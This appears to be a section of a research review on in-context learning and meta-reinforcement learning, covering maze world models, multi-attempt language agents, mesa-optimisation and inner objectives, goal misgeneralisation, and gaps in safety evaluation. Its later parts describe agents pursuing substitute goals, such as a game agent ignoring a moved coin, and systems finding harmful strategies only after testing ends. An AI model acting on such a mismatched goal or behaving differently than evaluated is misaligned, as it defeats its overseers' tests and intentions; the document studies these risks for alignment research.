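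| Training data | Known mazes, 10,000 steps | New mazes, 1 step | New mazes, 10 steps | New mazes, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 mazes, 10,000-step recordings | 25.05 | 16.37 | 21.24 | 24.65 |
| 128 mazes, 10,000-step recordings | 26.00 | 17.54 | 19.43 | 21.52 |
| 32,000 mazes, 100-step recordings | 20.48 | 18.45 | 19.24 | 20.31 |
| 128 mazes, 100-step recordings | 21.77 | 18.01 | 18.63 | 19.63 |

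The first two rows isolate the effect of variety. The model trained on 128 mazes was slightly better in its training mazes, but in new ones it ended with about twice the squared error of the model trained on 32,000. The model with more varied training did worse at the start, when it had almost no context, but was ahead within 10 steps.

Variety was much less useful with short recordings. A model trained on 100-step recordings from 32,000 mazes improved by less than 2 decibels over 10,000 steps, compared with more than 8 for the model trained on long recordings. Both models were trained on the same number of mazes, but the short recordings never required using evidence from thousands of steps earlier.

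The network also needs to retain that evidence. Wang, Chen and colleagues obtained the results above with a form of linear attention. An LSTM-based world model trained on the same long recordings reached 22.12 decibels in new mazes, and a model that used only the last four images reached 17.85. These comparisons change the network rather than the environments, so they show what a model needs to benefit from varied environments.

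Two further tests support the distinction between recognising and learning. Shuffling some of the images in the context worsened predictions more in the model trained on 32,000 mazes, as expected if it relied more on the context. That model also transferred better to simulated houses. After further training on 5,000 recordings from houses, it scored 22.04 in unfamiliar houses after 10,000 steps, compared with 16.46 for the model first trained on 128 mazes.

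With 40,000 house recordings, the model's predictions improved overall but became worse between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. The researchers suspect that training on these recordings, which were only 2,000 steps long, damaged the model's ability to use longer contexts. If so, later training can damage this ability even when it adds variety.

### Several attempts at one task

Agents must also discover useful information, but training that scores each attempt separately gives no credit for a failure that reveals how to succeed next time. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) addressed this with LaMer, which trains a language model over three attempts at the same task. LaMer applies the principle of the original recurrent agents but carries information between attempts as text. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong,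 and it can read this reflection and the record of the attempt when it tries again.

An action in attempt n receives credit for rewards in that attempt and in later ones:

credit = later reward in attempt n + Σ_{m>n} γ^(m−n) × reward in attempt m

When γ is 0.6, an action in the first attempt gets 60% of the credit for a success in the second and 36% for a success in the third, not counting the smaller discount within each attempt.

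Jiang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights. The benchmarks included the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the game MineSweeper, and the simulated shopping site Webshop. They compared LaMer with three prompting methods and four reinforcement learning algorithms, of which GiGPO was the strongest. LaMer and the reinforcement learning algorithms all used 24 attempts per task for each training update.

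| Success rate | GiGPO, 1 attempt | GiGPO, up to 3 | LaMer, 1 attempt | LaMer, up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt but gained much more from the next two. No prompting method exceeded 12.9% on any of the three benchmarks, even with three attempts. LaMer took about twice as long to train as the baselines because its attempts had to run one after another.

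To test LaMer on new kinds of task, the researchers used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. They trained it on four kinds of chore and tested it on two others. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and on 50.2% of tasks that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. The test chores resembled some of the training chores, which included heating objects and moving single ones.

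LaMer changed the training objective and the use of earlier attempts but kept the same environments as the baselines. Its results show that agents trained on the same varied tasks can differ greatly in how much they improve between attempts, but they don't show that more varied environments improve adaptation.

### Learning to exploit an opponent

*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to games in which the hidden task was the opponent's strategy, which the agent had to work out from the opponent's play. The agent played three games in a row against the same opponent and wrote a reflection after each one. In tic-tac-toe, the training opponents included a program that searched ahead, players with favourite patterns and random players. In Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game, the opponents ranged from cautious to aggressive.

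MAGE also changed the objective. If R_n is the result of attempt n, that attempt is rewarded for its improvement on the previous one, R_n − R_(n−1), with R_0 set to zero. Over three attempts these rewards add up to

R_1 + (R_2 − R_1) + (R_3 − R_2) = R_3

so only the final result counts and the agent can use the first two attempts to experiment. The cancellation is not exact in training, because Yang and colleagues discounted later attempts, but the aim is still a strong finish.

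They also used Qwen3-4B, and compared MAGE with LaMer, two algorithms that train on single attempts, and several prompting and memory methods. These are the success rates in the final attempt:

| Benchmark | GiGPO | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.4% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Kuhn poker | 65.6% | 59.4% | 65.6% |
| ALFWorld | 88.3% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| Sokoban | 71.9% | 68.8% | 77.3% |
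| WebShop | 79.7% | 70.3% | 100% |

In Yang and colleagues' tests, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on Sokoban and WebShop, the reverse of what Jiang and colleagues found. The two groups used different settings, and Yang and colleagues let the model reason at length before acting, so the benefit of training across attempts may depend on such details.

MAGE's share of draws rose from 81.2% to 100% over successive games against a tic-tac-toe program stronger than any in training. In Kuhn poker, it reached the theoretical maximum of 50.8% against a nearly optimal opponent. Both results show the agent could cope with new opponents, but neither required it to identify them. In tic-tac-toe, one sound strategy is enough to draw against anyone, so the rise in draws is better evidence of adaptation than the final score.

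MAGE changed both the environments and the objective, but two smaller tic-tac-toe experiments kept the objective fixed and changed only the opponents. In the first, an agent trained against a single opponent did slightly better than MAGE against the weaker search program, but was slower to reach its best result against the stronger one. In the second, an agent scored 67.2% when half its training opponents were search programs and half were patterned or random players, and 57.8% when the mixture was weighted towards patterned players. Balance could explain the difference, but the test opponent was a search program, so the agent trained on the weighted mixture may have had less practice against that kind of player.

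### When one action is right too often

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, trained language models on a series of different problems in the same environment. Between problems, the model rewrites a note about what it has learned, and training credits each step with its effect on later problems. In one game, the model crosses a frozen lake by choosing A, B, C or D, and each environment assigns these letters to the four directions at random. After training, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 18% to 45% on the first map in an environment, and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. The first-map rate can't go much higher than 45%, since the model starts with no information about which letter moves it in which direction, and its first step may lead into a hole.

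These experiments mainly changed the objective. The paper's appendix isolates one property of the environments, the balance between them, in a problem small enough to solve mathematically. At each step, the agent sees one of two contexts, which lists the reward for each action:

z⁽¹⁾ = (0.6, 0.4) with probability ρ, and z⁽²⁾ = (0.4, 0.6) with probability 1 − ρ

Action 1 is better in the first context and action 2 in the second. Nothing is hidden, so an agent that reads the context can always choose correctly. Its policy is

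P(action 1 | z) = σ( w₁z₁ − w₂z₂ + b₁ − b₂ )

where σ turns any number into a probability. The weights w₁ and w₂ let the agent respond to the context, while the biases b₁ and b₂ favour one action in both contexts.

If the contexts are equally common, the pushes on the biases cancel. Starting from zero, the biases stay at zero on average and the weights grow until the agent reads the context reliably. If the first context is more common, the biases initially change at the rate

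db₁/dt = −db₂/dt = 0.05(2ρ − 1)

At ρ = 0.8, b₁ therefore rises and b₂ falls, and the agent begins to favour action 1 in both contexts. The contexts are so similar that this shared preference at first outweighs what the agent learns about distinguishing them. By the same equations, any ρ above 0.504 makes the agent worse in the rarer context at the start of training.

The preference can last a long time because it reduces the average reward only slightly. At ρ = 0.8, always choosing action 1 earns 0.56 on average, while choosing the better action in each context earns 0.60. Chen, Shi and colleagues prove that the agent eventually learns to read the context for any ρ strictly between 0 and 1, if its weights can grow without limit. But in a simulation at ρ = 0.8, it still favoured action 1 in both contexts after 800,000 updates.

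With a small penalty on large weights, the preference could become permanent. At ρ = 0.5, the agent had no bias. At 0.4 or 0.6, it had a slight bias but performed almost equally well in both contexts. At 0.3 or below, or 0.7 or above, it strongly favoured one action whatever the context. Training therefore worked despite a slight imbalance, but not a large one. These figures depend on the size of the penalty and on how similar the contexts are.

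The consequences appear when the proportions change:

| Policy | Average reward when 80% of contexts favour action 1 | Average reward when 20% do |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose action 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Read the context | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the second case, the agent with a fixed preference earns less than the 0.50 it would get by choosing at random. Both contexts appeared in training, and only their frequencies are new. Training can settle on a fixed choice even though the evidence here is perfect. In the earlier example of the animal with two foods, a fixed choice was better because the evidence was unreliable.

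Balance removes the advantage of a fixed action, but when the context is hidden, the agent also needs a way to identify it. In the frozen-lake game, every letter is equally likely to mean any direction, so no letter is a good choice in general, and the agent can learn what each one means by moving and seeing where it ends up.

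## Whether varied environments favour learned optimisers

The frozen-lake agent has to work out its moves at run time, because the letters change meaning from one environment to the next. It could do this by searching, which means considering possible plans, scoring each one against a goal and carrying out the best. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argued that varied environments make training more likely to produce a network that searches like this, and that the network's goal may differ from the one used in training. This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, because such a network could stay skilful in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal.

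Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A *learned optimiser*, or mesa-optimiser, is a trained network that does this. The definition depends on what the system computes, not on how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

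### The argument from variety

Hubinger and colleagues start from the claim that good performance always requires some minimum amount of selection. They measure selection in bits, each of which halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training can do this selection in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can do some of it at run time by choosing among actions.

Suppose an environment comes in N versions, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training can supply P bits of selection. It spends f(x) bits on building a search that contributes x bits at run time, and divides the rest among the N versions. Each version then receives

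(P − f(x))/N + x

The search term isn't divided by N, because the network applies its search only to the version it is in. Another bit of search is therefore worth adding as long as it takes fewer than N bits of training to build.

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify f. The table shows the bits per version when P is 10,000 and f(x) = x², first without and then with an extra 1,000 bits for building any search at all.

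| Versions | No search | Best amount of search | Best choice with the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 (no search) |
| 20 | 500 | 505 | 500 (no search) |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 95 |

Search barely changes the total with two versions but doubles it with 200. With the extra penalty, search is worthwhile only for more than 63 versions. Some such penalty is plausible, because a half-built search may be useless and gradient descent mostly finds solutions it can reach through steady improvement. Induction heads pose the same difficulty, since neither half of the circuit helps much without the other.

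Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most doubtful assumption here is that every version needs a completely different policy. In most of the experiments described so far, the tasks share a structure, and a single formula such as ridge regression can handle an unlimited number of them. Variety then favours a network that computes its response at run time, but the computation need not be a search.

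A second argument for learned optimisers applies even when environments vary little. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a short search procedure can replace a long list of responses. For a large enough maze, a general path-finding program is shorter than a list of every turn, so a strong preference for short programs could produce search even if training used only that maze. Tic-tac-toe doesn't require search, because simple rules are enough for perfect play. A penalty on computing time would favour responses prepared during training over search.

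### Where the objective could go wrong

The last step concerns the goal of the search. Write O_base for the training objective and O_mesa for the objective inside the network. If the network with weights θ finds the best policy π_θ for its own objective, training selects

θ* = argmax_θ E[ O_base(π_θ) ], where π_θ = argmax_π E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

Training scores only the resulting policy, so any internal objective that leads to good behaviour in the training environments will score well. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent gets a reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward until they enter a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

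Variety could ease this problem or worsen it. Training with doors of many colours would separate the two goals. But Hubinger and colleagues expect complex environments to offer more substitute goals and to make them more useful. A network that pursues a substitute doesn't have to work out at run time how each action serves the training objective. An environment can therefore be varied enough to favour learned search, yet not vary the features that would reveal the search's goal.

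### Two bandit agents with the same behaviour

Adaptation alone doesn't show that an agent searches or has an objective of its own. On the earlier bandit with one good arm and one bad one, an agent can play optimally by tracking d, the running balance of evidence for arm 1 over arm 2, and choosing arm 1 when d is positive and arm 2 when d is negative. It does this without comparing plans or representing the goal of winning.

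A second agent could use the same number to calculate each arm's chance of winning, work out the expected wins from each plan for the remaining pulls, and choose the plan with the most. This agent is an optimiser by the definition above. Yet the two agents choose the same arm after every history, except when arms tie, so an observer can't distinguish them by their choices alone.

| System | What it does during an episode |
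|---|---|
| Belief updater | Revises its estimate of the task, as the coin predictor does |
| Adaptive rule | Maps a summary of the history to an action, as the first bandit agent does |
| Learned optimiser | Compares candidates by an objective it represents, as the second bandit agent does |

Researchers disagreed about this distinction on the Alignment Forum. *Matt Botvinick on the Spontaneous Emergence of Learning* summarises an interview with a DeepMind neuroscientist about recurrent agents like those of Wang and colleagues, in which a second learning algorithm had seemed to emerge unplanned. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah commented that this was basic reinforcement learning theory, because when an agent can't observe the task directly, its best policy must depend on its history. Shah accepted the description "a separate learning algorithm", but regarded the results as almost no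 evidence that the weights encode a search, because they showed only how a good policy behaves.

Nevan Wichers, commenting on the same post, suggested that the choices might be explained by a simple rule of usually picking the image that has recently earned the most reward and occasionally picking one at random. Another commenter, gwern, answered that such networks do more than repeat recently rewarded choices, because their internal states track the statistics that an optimal Bayesian player needs. The experiments by Mikulik and colleagues support this, but a network can track those statistics and then apply a fixed rule to them, as the first bandit agent does.

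The post's author pointed to stronger cases, including the agents that found targets in mazes and those whose choices in the two-step task looked model-based. The two-step result is weak evidence of planning, because stored responses can produce the same choices. Hubinger and colleagues had described these recurrent agents as the existing systems closest to learned optimisers, but Hubinger agreed in the discussion that the results showed little about the networks' internal structure.

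Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) uses a broader definition of learned optimisation that includes any inner reinforcement learning algorithm. The essay lists four conditions for such an algorithm to emerge: observations related to reward, observations related to past actions, a lasting memory and a distribution of tasks. It argues that ordinary training usually meets all four, since even a single maze becomes a set of tasks if the agent starts from random positions. But the essay is mainly about learned planning, and it describes the behavioural evidence for that as weak.

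The essay's strongest argument for planning comes from the formula for the best policy, which averages over possible tasks. An agent could approximate that average by imagining several tasks, finding a good action for each and weighing the results, which would resemble planning. The essay acknowledges that a network might instead learn a shortcut for computing the average. The coin predictor uses such a shortcut, averaging over every possible bias with only two counts.

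Part of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimisation is "notoriously difficult to define". Varied tasks often produce learned optimisers under the broad definition, but to show this under the narrow one, researchers would have to find the candidates and the objective inside the network.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

The most direct evidence of that kind comes from transformers trained on regression. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proved that one layer of linear attention can reproduce a step of gradient descent, the method that ordinary training uses to reduce error.

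Suppose the context contains two points on a line through the origin, (1, 0.5) and (2, 1). Starting from a slope of 0, one step with a learning rate of 0.3 gives a slope of

(0.3/2) × (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) = 0.375

and a prediction of 1.5 at x = 4. The attention layer gets the same prediction without calculating a slope. It multiplies the new input by each earlier one, which gives scores of 4 and 8, and uses the scores to weight the earlier outputs: 0.15 × (4 × 0.5 + 8 × 1) = 1.5.

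When von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on a stream of new regression tasks, its weights matched their construction. They expected this mechanism to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved from labelled examples to predicting the next item in a sequence. In the simplest version, a random matrix W* determined how each observation s_t led to the next, apart from some noise. Every sequence had a new matrix, so the network could not minimise its loss by storing one. The proposed inner objective was to find a matrix Φ that fits the sequence so far:

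L_t(Φ) = Σ_{t'<t} ½ ‖ s_{t'+1} − Φ s_{t'} ‖²

A trained layer of linear attention carried out one gradient step on this objective almost exactly. Networks with several such layers also had a very regular structure, and the researchers could describe each attention head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200.

The evidence for ordinary transformers is less direct. Their errors fell with context length almost exactly as the proposed algorithm predicted, even though the researchers had tuned that algorithm for accuracy rather than to match the network. Linear decoders could also predict the next observation better from later layers than from earlier ones, as expected if each layer improves an internal estimate. But other algorithms that improve their predictions from layer to layer could produce the same decoding result.

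These networks fit the definition of a learned optimiser better than the bandit agents do, because the objective is specific and the computation reduces it step by step. Whether they represent the objective explicitly is debatable, since the attention layer in the two-point example never calculates an error or compares two slopes. The objective also concerns only how well a model fits the context and includes no preference about events in the outside world.

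One test did show an inner objective that suited training but not a new task. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their sequence-trained transformers ordinary regression examples in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂. The networks had learned to treat each item as a predictor of the next, so they also used y₁ to predict x₂. With n examples, this adds n − 1 false pairs to the n real ones. The error rose before it fell, and the final solution was not the best available. Training a separator token to place between examples improved the results considerably. The mismatch was harmless, but it arose because the networks applied assumptions from training to data that violated them.

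The main experiments in these two papers can't show whether variety caused the optimisation, because they used new tasks throughout training. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent if the way its training sequences begin meets a certain condition. Recovering the true distribution requires a stronger condition. The details of the data therefore matter as well as the number of different tasks.

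Experiments that varied the number of tasks give mixed support to the idea that varied environments favour learned optimisers. With more regression tasks, transformers moved from averaging stored tasks towards ridge regression, which gradient descent can approximate. With more Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues' transformers developed induction heads. Both solutions handle new tasks, but an induction head looks for earlier matches and doesn't fit a model by reducing an error. Von Oswald and colleagues found that this kind of matching became less accurate as the number of dimensions in the observations increased, while least-squares fitting lost little accuracy. The structure of the tasks may therefore determine whether a general solution resembles optimisation.

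### When reward and a correlated signal come apart

Evidence about the goals of trained agents comes mainly from ordinary reinforcement learning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video-game agent that earned a reward only for collecting a coin, which was usually at the end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal.

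*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) relates the problem to how often training separates the two goals. If the coin is elsewhere in 1% of levels, an agent that always goes to the end still collects 99% of the coins, so training on average reward does little to change it. The paper proves that minimising the largest expected shortfall from the best possible reward is robust to this problem. An agent that always goes to the end falls short by a whole coin in the levels where the coin is elsewhere, however rare they are. As with the unbalanced contexts in *Connect the Dots*, including informative cases in training isn't enough if they barely affect the average.

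Neither result shows what an agent that learns within an episode would pursue. A test could add a light to the two-armed bandit. During training, the light would flash after every win. During testing, one arm would win more often and the other would make the light flash more often. If the agent came to prefer the second arm, that would show it had learned to treat the light as success. It wouldn't show that the agent was searching, because the first bandit agent would behave the same way if it updated d from the light instead of the reward.

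### Testing the whole episode

An agent that adapts can behave differently later in an episode, whether or not it searches. On MineSweeper, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt but much better within three attempts. A one-attempt test would have ranked GiGPO higher and missed much of what LaMer could do.

The same applies to safety tests. Vaniver, a participant in the Alignment Forum discussion, pointed out that a system may learn at run time an ability that its safety case assumes it lacks. Hubinger and colleagues give a more specific example, in which a network has a simple, acceptable way to achieve its objective and finds a harmful one only after running for longer. That example assumes a learned optimiser, but an adaptive rule could also lead to harmful actions after a history that did not occur in testing.

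Evaluators therefore need to measure behaviour at several points in an episode and let the agent keep whatever memory it will have in deployment. They also need episodes as long as those expected in deployment, because results from shorter ones may not carry over. Genewein and colleagues' networks became less accurate on sequences longer than those in training, and Lange and Sprekeler's maze agents, trained with short lifetimes, didn't start exploring when they had more time.

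Length alone is not enough, since two agents with the same weights can behave differently after different experiences. Evaluators can test for this by giving copies of an agent different histories and then the same current observation. They can't try every history, because even twenty pulls with two possible outcomes each allow more than a million. But if they knew that the agent's choices depended only on d, they would need to check just 21 values after the twentieth pull.
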